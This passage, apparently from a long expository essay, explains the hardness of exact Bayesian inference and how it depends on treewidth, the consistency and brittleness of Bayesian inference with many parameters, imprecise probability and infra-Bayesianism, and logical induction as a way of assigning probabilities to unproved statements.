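operations. The cost is proportional to the number of variables but exponential in the treewidth. Peyrard and colleagues therefore advise checking the treewidth before giving up on exact inference, since a large number of variables is not in itself the problem. For 1,024 yes/no variables, the formula gives:

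| How the variables are linked | Treewidth | Operations, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Chain or tree | 1 | 4,100 |
| Grid, 4 by 256 | 4 | 33,000 |
| Grid, 32 by 32 | 32 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Every variable linked to every other | 1,023 | 10^311 |

People who build networks often limit the number of parents each variable has, which keeps the tables small but does not guarantee a low treewidth. For example, if each variable in a square grid has only the variables above it and to its left as parents, the treewidth still grows with the side length of the grid. For a 100-by-100 grid, the formula gives more than 10^34 operations.

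Finding the best order in which to remove variables is NP-hard, but simple rules, such as always removing the variable that currently has the fewest neighbours, often find a good one. A poor order slows the calculation, but the answer is still exact.

*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, shows that no method that accepts arbitrary networks can be fast on those of high treewidth, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that the time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper leaves open whether a method could exploit some special feature of a network, such as being drawable on paper without crossing lines.

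### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A method could be impractically slow on networks built to encode difficult formulas and still be fast on every network that a doctor or engineer would use. Whether this happens is partly an empirical question.

One way to study typical networks is to generate them at random. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (Gao, 2012) analyses two-layer networks in which each finding depends on a fixed number of randomly chosen causes. With three causes per finding, the treewidth of a large network almost certainly stays small if there is less than one finding for every six causes. Above about 0.63 findings per cause, it almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of causes, so low treewidth disappears while the network still has few links. But real networks are not random,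 and Gao concludes that purely random ones are a poor test for methods that rely on low treewidth.

Exact inference is also hard in QMR-DT, a network built for real medical diagnosis that links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, examined its performance on a standard set of difficult diagnostic cases. The largest group of variables that were all neighbours had a median size of 151.5, so the treewidth is above 150 in a typical case, which rules out variable elimination.

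Another exact method, designed for this network, uses the particular form of its tables. Each finding that is present roughly doubles the work, while findings that the doctor has checked and found absent add very little. The method could handle about 20 present findings, but the cases had a median of 36 and a maximum of 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more present findings.

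They developed an approximate method for the same cases rather than concluding that diagnosis was hopeless. In their view, the two hardness theorems do not imply that exact and approximate inference are "equally hard" in practice. Engineers routinely get good approximate solutions to problems about solids and fluids that nobody can solve exactly.

Other real systems vary widely in treewidth. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated upper and lower bounds on the treewidth of 25 datasets. A map of the US power grid with 4,941 points has a treewidth between 10 and 18, while a set of Facebook connections among 4,039 people has a treewidth between 142 and 247. The treewidth of the links between about 250,000 Wikipedia pages is at least 1,007. These datasets are not Bayesian networks, but if a model had one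 yes/no variable for each point and a table for each link, variable elimination would be easy on the power grid and infeasible on the other two.

When the true structure is too complex, a simpler network may still fit the data well. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), there is evidence that limiting treewidth does little harm to how well a network describes real datasets, and it may even improve predictions on new data. Finding the best network within such a limit is again NP-hard, except when the limit is 1. Bayesian Programming's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* also points out that each added independence assumption loses some information and replaces the original problem with a different one.

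### Is long-range forecasting intractable?

Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Some argue that even a very improbable catastrophe can justify large costs today if it would be bad enough. One objection uses Cooper's theorem to argue that this principle cannot guide finite agents:

- If a catastrophe is possible and would be bad enough, we ought to take costly steps against it.
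- If it is impossible, we ought not to.
- Unless P = NP, no efficient method can take any network of beliefs about the future and always tell whether a given event has a probability above 0.
- So no efficient method can always tell us what we ought to do.

Stenseke argues more broadly that choosing actions by their consequences, following general moral rules and learning to be virtuous all lead to intractable problems if the agent must do them optimally. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that agents have to trade the quality of a decision against the time it takes.

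Stenseke's conclusion is about perfect forecasting, which few people expected anyone to achieve. The objection to longtermism has to show that limited agents cannot forecast well enough to act, and Cooper's theorem does not show this. The theorem does not involve time, so it applies as much to next month's budget as to the next millennium. It also concerns a method that must work on every network, whereas a forecaster needs answers about a few events from one model. Anyone who has calculated a probability must have used a model simple enough to make the calculation possible.

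Deciding whether a catastrophe is possible is often easy, too. One scenario that leads to it and has a nonzero probability is enough to show that it is, and checking a proposed scenario is quick. Telling a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion is usually much harder, because it requires relative accuracy, which is NP-hard to guarantee. Simple random sampling would produce the rarer event only about once in a billion draws. An objection to estimates of how large small risks are would therefore be stronger than an objection to claims that they are possible.

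Defenders of the objection can reply that a bad event is not necessarily in a part of the network where inference is easy. They can add that forecasters have well-tested models of the climate but nothing comparable for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, and so cannot tell which simple model to trust. This is a good reason for caution about such forecasts, but the problem is a lack of evidence, and it would be just as serious if P = NP and every calculation were fast.

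When a forecaster gives probabilities for hundreds of logically connected claims, it can be hard to check whether those probabilities are coherent. Suppose the claims are the clauses of a long formula, and the forecaster assigns probability 1 to each. These probabilities are coherent only if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true, so checking coherence means solving the satisfiability problem.

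## With many unknown parameters, do the data or the prior decide the answer?

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayesian can become increasingly certain of a wrong answer. If a problem has only a few unknown parameters and the true process is among the hypotheses, enough data will correct almost any prior. But when there are very many parameters, details of the prior that nobody considered can determine the answer, sometimes no matter how much data there is.

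### When the data decide

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a bag of 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the always-heads coin is 1 / (1 + 101/2^10), or about 91%. The answer hardly changes if the person thinks the bag holds 100 coins. Even someone who thinks it holds a million will eventually conclude that they drew the always-heads coin, because each further head doubles the odds, which reach about 1,000 to 1 after 30 heads.

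Statisticians call a prior consistent if the posterior concentrates around the true parameter values as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, review when this happens. For independent observations of the same process, it is enough that:

- There are finitely many parameters, and the probabilities of the observations change smoothly with them.
- Different parameter values give different probabilities to the observations.
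- The true values are among those considered.
- The prior gives some probability to every region around the true values, however small.

*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) points out that if the prior also has a continuous, positive density, Bayesians with different priors end up agreeing with each other and with the best non-Bayesian methods.

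### Infinitely many parameters

If an observation can be any positive whole number, and each number has its own unknown probability, there are infinitely many parameters. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior for this problem that gives some probability to every region around the truth and still leads to the wrong answer. The true distribution in his example is geometric (each number's probability is a fixed fraction of the one before) with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

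This can happen because two distributions can give every number nearly the same probability, yet their probabilities for rare numbers can still differ by huge factors. With enough observations, some rare numbers appear, and those factors can outweigh everything else.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts how some statisticians objected that Freedman had needed to know the true distribution to build the prior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore looked at priors that working Bayesians had proposed. One was for estimating a quantity from measurements whose random errors have an unknown distribution. If the true error distribution has three peaks of a certain shape, the Bayesian estimate swings forever between a value too high and one too low, even though the plain average of the measurements converges on the right answer. The prior works whenever the error distribution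 has a single peak and falls away on both sides, so the failure is easy to miss.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives a simpler case, which Linero first met as a reviewer of someone else's work. Suppose we want to learn the whole distribution of a continuous quantity, such as height. We start with a guess at the distribution and treat the guess as worth α observations. After N measurements, the estimate is

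α/(α + N) × guess + N/(α + N) × observed data.

If α is fixed, the weight on the guess falls to 0 as N grows. The trouble starts if we are unsure what the guess is worth and put a prior on α too. The model behind this formula, called a Dirichlet process, concentrates probability on separate points, so it predicts that some measurements will repeat exactly. Repeats are rarer when α is larger. Exact measurements of a continuous quantity never repeat, so the data keep favouring a larger α, and α can grow as fast as N. The outcome then depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off at large values:

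| Prior on α | Final weight on the guess |
|---|---|
| Half-normal (falls off fastest) | 0% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 32% |
| Half-Cauchy (falls off slowest) | 100% |

With the half-Cauchy prior, the posterior converges on the original guess whatever the true distribution is. All three priors are familiar, and few people would expect the choice among them to matter with a million measurements.

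Lorraine Schwartz found a condition in 1965 that rules out such failures. The prior must give some probability to distributions close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute this divergence, divide the probability that the true distribution gives to an observation by the probability that the other distribution gives to it, then average the logarithm of that ratio. Linero's model fails this condition because every distribution it can produce is made of separate points, while the true one is smooth. Spreading each point into a small bell curve removes the problem.

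A prior that looks more neutral can also do worse. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) study a response that depends in an unknown way on an infinite list of yes/no traits. The Bayes estimates converge on the truth in every case under a certain mixture of normal priors, but they usually fail to converge on it if flat priors replace the normal ones.

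Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that a Bayesian can be certain in advance of converging on the truth, because the exceptions together have probability 0 under that person's own prior. But with many parameters, the cases one person considers negligible can be the ones another person expects. Suppose there are 10,000 yes/no parameters. One person gives each an independent 50% chance of being "yes", and another gives each an independent 55% chance. They barely disagree about any single parameter, yet the first is almost certain that fewer than 5,250 are "yes", and the second is almost certain that more are.

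Ritov (2025) argues in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that nobody can hold an honest prior over thousands of parameters. A seemingly modest prior that treats the parameters as similar and unrelated implies near-certainty that the average of the first half will match the average of the second half, and few people who adopt such a prior mean to commit to that.

Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They recommend trying a prior on imaginary data first and changing it if the posterior looks absurd. This check would expose the problem with the measurement errors only if someone thought to try a distribution with three peaks.

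### Brittleness

In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan asked how much posteriors can differ when their priors agree on everything the user has specified. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. Specifying a complete prior over all such distributions would take infinitely many decisions, so we might specify a prior for only the first k moments (the averages of X, X², and so on up to X^k). Many complete priors fit this specification, and they all give the same expected mean before any data arrive.

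The brittleness theorem implies that these priors can give very different posteriors despite this agreement. For any k and any number of observations, if the measurements are precise enough, some of the priors give a posterior mean as close to 0 as we like and others give one as close to 1 as we like. The only requirement is that the prior for the moments has a density. The posterior is stable if there are only finitely many unknown parameters.

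For example, model A is a family of distributions with one parameter, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Most of the probability lies near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. By symmetry, the posterior mean after a single observation of 0.5 is 1/2.

Model B is the same except in a tiny gap around 0.5, where it divides the density by a billion unless θ is at least 0.999. An observation in the gap is now extremely improbable for almost every value of θ. For θ above 0.999, it is improbable only by a factor of about a thousand, as before. The posterior odds therefore favour θ above 0.999 by more than 1,000 to 1, and the posterior mean is close to 1. A mirror-image model gives a mean close to 0.

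Models A and B are close in the theorem's sense because the total variation distance between them is small. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the gap is a millionth wide, no event's probability changes by more than about a millionth. But Bayes' rule depends on the ratios between the probabilities that different hypotheses give to the observed event, and those ratios change by a factor of a billion. The theorem also holds for the Prokhorov distance, which treats small shifts in the values as small differences too.

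One objection is that nobody could have put the gap at 0.5 without already knowing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so rejecting such priors would mean rejecting the whole method. This reply defends the theorem as a worst-case result, but it doesn't show that a prior someone chose in advance is likely to have a gap in the wrong place. They also accept that these bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

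Another reply is to use a stricter measure of closeness. Owhadi and colleagues test one that requires every distribution under consideration to give the observed data nearly the same probability. In their example, the quantity of interest is the chance that a value exceeds 3/4, and before the data the priors allow at most 50%. If the distributions must agree exactly on the probability of the data, the limit stays at 50%, but nobody can learn anything. If each may differ from a reference value by a factor of 2, the limit rises to 80%, and a factor of 10 raises it to 99%. Small tolerances also add up. With a factor of 1.01 per observation, the limit is about 88% after 100 observations and above 99.99% after 500. Bayesians learn from differences in how well hypotheses predict the data, and the same differences make the posterior sensitive. Closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a weaker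 kind of robustness, but nobody can establish from discrete data that two distributions are close in this sense.

The theorem also depends on very precise data. Owhadi and colleagues give a formula for how precise a single observation must be in one version of the problem. With one moment specified, it guarantees that some prior gives a posterior mean above 0.9 if the observation is accurate to about a millionth. With ten moments, the same guarantee needs more than 40 decimal places, which no instrument provides. (The posterior may be brittle with less precise data, but the formula does not establish it.)

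Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a deliberately imprecise "coarsened" posterior, which conditions on the event that data from the model would be close to the observed data, instead of exactly equal to them. If we learn only that an observation lies between 0.45 and 0.55, a gap a millionth wide makes almost no difference. A convenient version amounts to raising the probability of the data to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and α is a number the user chooses. With α = 100, 10,000 observations count as about 99, and no amount of data counts as more than 100. This stops tiny errors in the model from adding up, but the posterior never becomes fully certain, even if the model is exactly right.

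Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, prefer to treat a prior as a provisional assumption. The modeller works out its consequences, checks them against the data and revises the model if they look wrong. They admit that this risks using the same data twice, to choose the model and then to confirm it. Many practitioners nevertheless work this way, and the check would catch a model that made the observed data a billion times less likely than expected.

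### Ignoring how the sample was drawn

In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which a natural prior leads a Bayesian to ignore useful information. Ritov and colleagues illustrate it with a university survey. The university uses the many details it knows about each student to set that student's chance of selection. A statistician knows these chances and wants to estimate the share of all students who are firstborn.

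The Horvitz–Thompson estimator solves the problem by weighting each answer. A firstborn student who had a 1/4 chance of selection counts as four, standing in for three similar students who were probably left out. The estimate is the weighted count divided by the number of students, selected or not. It converges to the true fraction of firstborns with no assumptions about how being firstborn relates to anything else. If no student's chance of selection is too close to zero, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

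A Bayesian would put a prior on the function that gives the probability of being firstborn for each possible student record. If this prior doesn't depend on the selection chances, they cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the posterior is the same whatever they were. Here is a case where that matters:

1. Of 2,000 students, half have a 3/4 chance of selection and half have a 1/4 chance. About 750 of the first group and 250 of the second end up in the sample.
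2. In the first group 3/4 are firstborn, and in the second 1/4 are. The true share is 50%.
3. The sample contains about 562 firstborns from the first group and 63 from the second, or 62.5% of the sample.
4. Weighting gives 562/(3/4) + 63/(1/4), or about 1,000 firstborns among 2,000 students, which is correct.

If 62.5% of both groups were firstborn, the unweighted sample would show the same total. When records are so detailed that no two students are alike, someone who ignores the selection chances cannot tell these cases apart. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains Robins and Ritov's conclusion that no method that ignores these chances can be uniformly consistent. With such a method, no sample size guarantees a good estimate for every possible pattern of selection and birth order.

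Bayesians have two main answers. One is to assume that students with similar traits have similar probabilities of being firstborn. If the probability varies smoothly enough with the traits, the posterior converges, and it can be more accurate than the weighted estimate. But with hundreds of traits on each record, there may be no good reason to expect such smoothness. The other answer is to make the prior depend on the students' chances of being selected, for example by letting the share of firstborns vary with those chances. Suitable priors of this kind give essentially the same result as the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

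Ritov and colleagues object that such a prior no longer expresses anyone's beliefs, since learning how the university picked its sample gives no reason to change one's mind about who is firstborn. This objection is too strong, because the university chose the selection chances using facts about the students, and those facts might be related to birth order. A prior that makes selection chance and birth order independent for every student implies near-certainty that they are uncorrelated overall, which is much more than ignorance justifies. The example is a good argument against the independence prior, but a weaker one against Bayesian methods in general.

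### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In most of these examples, the problem is realizable, meaning that the true process is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of the world cannot assume that its problems are realizable. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent and the model itself, so it would not fit inside the agent's memory.

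One guarantee still holds with many unknown parameters. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of log2(1/p) bits. If a hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,000, the Bayesian's total penalty will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits, because the Bayesian's probability for any sequence of events is at least 1/1,000 of the probability the hypothesis gives it. This is true even if none of the hypotheses is true.

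But it guarantees only that the reasoner will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis available, which may be poor. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two possibilities, a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If heads leads by 20, the odds are over 3,000 to 1. In a long run of fair tosses the lead keeps changing sides, so the reasoner keeps swinging between near-certainty in 40% and near-certainty in 60%. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, probabilities may not be calibrated, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and conclusions about causes may be wrong.

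If one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the rest, the posterior usually settles on it. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which may have little to do with the question at hand. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of fitting a bell curve. With enough data, the curve will have the right mean and standard deviation. Under that curve, the probability of a deviation of six standard deviations or more is about 1 in 500 million, but under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation it can be as high as 1 in 36. Anyone would notice a mismatch that extreme, but a milder one could go unnoticed and still matter for estimates of rare disasters.

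### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, and the reasoner no longer has to decide how likely each one is. A common rule is to find each action's lowest expected value across the set, then choose the action whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the set contains a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 45 cents. In the worst case the ticket is worth 40 cents, so the reasoner refuses it. The reasoner refuses a ticket on tails at the same price for the same reason. Both tickets together cost 90 cents and are sure to pay $1, so the reasoner would buy the pair. A Bayesian who gives the two possibilities equal weight would buy either ticket alone.

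If someone offers single tickets on 1,000 different coins and the coins are fair, the cautious reasoner gives up about $50. If the seller has picked coins with a 40% chance of heads and offers only tickets on heads, the cautious reasoner avoids losing about $50. The rule therefore makes most sense when an opponent may exploit the reasoner's mistakes, or when a loss would be disastrous.

New evidence can also make a set of probabilities less informative, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose we toss a fair coin and a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is 50%. We then learn that both coins landed the same way. If the other coin's chance of heads is y, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is now y, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Owhadi and colleagues describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation. A worst-case reasoner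 who allowed every prior in their theorem could know less after precise measurements than before.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to apply sets of probability distributions to agents that learn and act over time. Its hypotheses can describe only part of the world. For example, "every even-numbered toss lands heads" stands for the set of all distributions in which this is true, whatever happens on the odd-numbered tosses. An agent can learn this rule and benefit from it even if the odd tosses come from a process too complicated for it to model. The true distribution must still lie inside one of the agent's sets, but the agent need not be able to describe it exactly.

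If an agent updates each distribution in its set separately and then looks for the worst case again, it may abandon a plan that it rightly judged best at the start. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by also tracking the probability each distribution assigned to the observations, and how well its plan would have done if it had observed something else.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to agents that learn by trial and error. These agents aim for good worst-case performance, so achieving it doesn't show that they do better in ordinary conditions. The choice of set matters as much as the choice of prior did. A small set may leave out the truth, while a very large one can make every action look so dangerous that the agent does nothing useful.

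## How can a reasoner give sensible probabilities to statements it has not yet proved?

Mathematicians often estimate how likely a statement is before anyone has proved or refuted it. Suppose we want to know whether an arbitrary 100-digit number N is prime. Yuan suggests 1/ln N, roughly 1 in 230, as a reasonable first estimate, because about that share of the numbers near N are prime. Noticing that the last digit is odd doubles the probability to 1 in 115, and finding that N is not divisible by 3 raises it to about 1 in 77. Calculation alone has tripled the estimate, which could not happen with coherent probabilities because they must be 1 or 0 from the start.

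### Early proposals

The first proposals, including Hacking's, loosened the rules of probability. Good suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners as early as 1950. In 2004, Gaifman proposed that probabilities need to be coherent only within a limited collection of sentences, as judged by deductions that use only sentences in that collection.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal addressed a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists counted the explanation as strong support for the theory. But if a scientist already gives the evidence E probability 1, updating on E by Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a theory T unchanged. Garber proposed that the scientist updates on a newly learned fact, "T entails E".

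In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gives an example. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. If the person had thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway, the probability that it is right is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

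This explains how a logical discovery can count as evidence, but the calculation needs a probability for another mathematical claim, that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. Garber's proposal does not explain how to choose such probabilities.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard for any method that assigns these probabilities quickly. It uses a sequence of enormous numbers:

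- The first is 3^3, or 27.
- The second is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987.
- The third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.
- Each later number applies the previous operation repeatedly, just as the third repeats exponentiation.

Probably no one will ever know the first digit of the third number. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. Under this law, the digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. Without a shortcut for computing these digits, 30.1% is the only reasonable probability for "the nth number starts with a 1". A method passes the Benford test if, within a set time limit, it produces probabilities for these sentences that approach 30.1% as n grows.

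A programmer could pass by typing in 30.1%, so the researchers also defined a general version. It covers any sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. To check this, we let short, fast programs pick out sentences from the sequence. If the coin's bias is p, then among the first m sentences that a program k bits long picks out, the share of true ones must stay within

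c × k × √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. Real coin tosses would almost surely pass this check.

The algorithm passes the general test by estimating a sentence's probability from a suitable comparison class. It takes simple classes that contain the sentence and counts how often their already settled members were true. It then checks each candidate probability against other simple ways of dividing up the same cases, and chooses the one that does best on these checks.

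This approach doesn't ensure that the probabilities of related sentences are consistent with each other. It was also unclear whether the algorithm's probabilities would converge for sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted. Whether any method could pass the general test and also become coherent in the limit was still an open question.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts instead from logical relations between sentences. Its main condition applies to any three lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly. If exactly one of the three nth sentences is provably true for every n, then the probabilities given to those three sentences at stage n must add up to nearly 1 once n is large, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. When two of the lists contain only contradictions, whose probabilities must approach 0, the third contains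 only theorems, and their probabilities must approach 1.

They found an algorithm that meets these conditions, but had no reason to expect it to assign a probability of 10% to "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7". It wasn't clear how to combine this algorithm, which could learn logical relations, with the method that could learn frequencies.

### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction achieves both with one requirement, a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that runs for infinitely many days.

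A deductive process is a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees this list and sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. It must buy or sell any quantity of tickets at that price, where each ticket is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

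A trader is a program that computes how many tickets to buy or sell each day, and it may use that day's prices and all earlier ones. The time it takes to plan day n's trades can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Many tickets will remain unsettled for a long time, so we need a way to value them. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, makes every sentence on that day's list true, and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash (which may be negative), plus $1 for each ticket it holds on a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for each such ticket it has sold.

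A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the most the trader could have lost before then is $49.50, in a world where the sentence is false. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each ticket is worth 50 cents more than it cost. The gains grow without limit, so this trader exploits the market.

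A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one set of tickets pays $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this indefinitely.

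Under this criterion, a reasoner is still acceptable if a trader who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can win a few cents from it. But if some fast method predicted digit after digit, a trader could use it to win without limit, so an acceptable reasoner would have to take the method into account when setting its prices.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Each day, it works as follows:

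1. List the traders. A program can do this by pairing every possible trading program with every time limit of the permitted kind. On day n it uses the first n traders.
2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each budget of b dollars, make a copy that follows the same strategy but scales down any trade that could leave it more than b dollars in debt in some plausible world.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so the weights add up to 1.
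4. Find prices at which this combined trader cannot profit, whichever plausible world is the true one.

The last step has to find prices that suit the trades, even though the trades depend on the prices. One rule for adjusting prices raises the price of each sentence by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, without going above 1 or below 0. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

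At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. Neither trade can make money, because a ticket never pays more than $1 or less than $0.

Suppose a market has one sentence and one trader, which buys 0.6 − p tickets when the price is p dollars, with a negative number meaning a sale. At 50 cents the trader buys a tenth of a ticket, and at 80 cents it sells a fifth. At 60 cents it does nothing, so the algorithm sets the price at 60 cents. If the trader instead bought a whole ticket at any price below 60 cents and sold one at 60 cents or above, it would trade at every price and gain in at least one of the two possible worlds. The continuity requirement rules out such traders.

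If a second trader joins with half the weight and buys 0.9 − p tickets before weighting, the combined order is (0.6 − p) + ½(0.9 − p), which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price, the first trader sells a tenth of a ticket and the second, after weighting, buys a tenth.

Suppose the market has a long series of similar sentences, 90% of which turn out to be true. The first trader loses an average of 2 cents on each sentence, and the second gains the same amount. The first trader's copies gradually reach their loss limits, starting with those that have the smallest budgets, and the price moves towards 90 cents. The algorithm learns because only successful traders keep their influence over prices.

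To see why the full algorithm works, suppose trader k exploits the market. Its losses have some limit, so a copy with a large enough budget b never has to scale down its trades. That copy's gains grow without limit, and the combined trader receives a fixed share of them. The other copies together can lose at most $2, because the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all traders and budgets is 2, so the combined trader's gains would also grow without limit.

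But the algorithm prevents this by searching for an approximate fixed point at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. These amounts add up to no more than $1 over all time, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The idea of choosing probabilities that leave a bettor nothing to gain predates logical induction. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used it in 2005 to forecast ordinary events and called it "defensive forecasting". Logical induction applies it to every sentence of a formal language and to all efficient traders at once.

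### Convergence and coherence

The proof of every useful property of a logical inductor shows that some trader could exploit the prices if they lacked that property. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy below 40 and sell above 60, gaining more than 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are coherent, although no program can compute them exactly. Suppose a sentence has a proof but its price settles at 95 cents. A trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a ticket every day, gaining a sure 5 cents each time. Such trading forces the price toward $1. Similar strategies force the prices of refutable sentences toward 0 and make the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up correctly.

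If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a ticket when the price reached 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reached 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but its number of tickets would grow without limit, and they would all pay out in some plausible world.

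Garrabrant and colleagues also show that these limiting probabilities can be used to predict observations. They add sentences to stand for observations that the axioms don't settle. Any pattern that a program can generate then has a positive probability, with a higher guaranteed minimum for simpler patterns. The same reasoner can therefore handle both empirical and logical uncertainty.

Logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, so they cannot become certain of every true general law. A logical inductor for arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will appear in proofs of up to a million symbols, or up to any other length that a program can compute. It never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent, because consistent axioms for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. This limitation seems acceptable in exchange for computability, since the finite claims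 cover every proof that anyone could check.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Logical induction is valuable because its probabilities can become accurate before the proofs appear. Having all the right probabilities in the limit would not be enough, since a reasoner could achieve that just by giving every sentence probability 0 until someone proves it.

Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this as a general law. The program takes 2^n days to run on input n, which is more than a quadrillion days when n is 50. The sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program would prove it. The probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

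If the prices kept dropping to 90 cents, a trader could buy a ticket, wait for the proof, collect 10 cents of profit and repeat. The trader could do this without knowing why the pattern holds, as long as it had a quick way to write down the sentences, all of which turn out to be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the working relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After enough of them turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust a new formula without a proof.

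Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences whose truth they cannot predict. In the same example, the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on day n may each be well below 1, but their sum approaches 1 as n grows. If the program tends to print 2 whenever some faster program prints 17, traders can use that pattern too, and the prices will reflect it.

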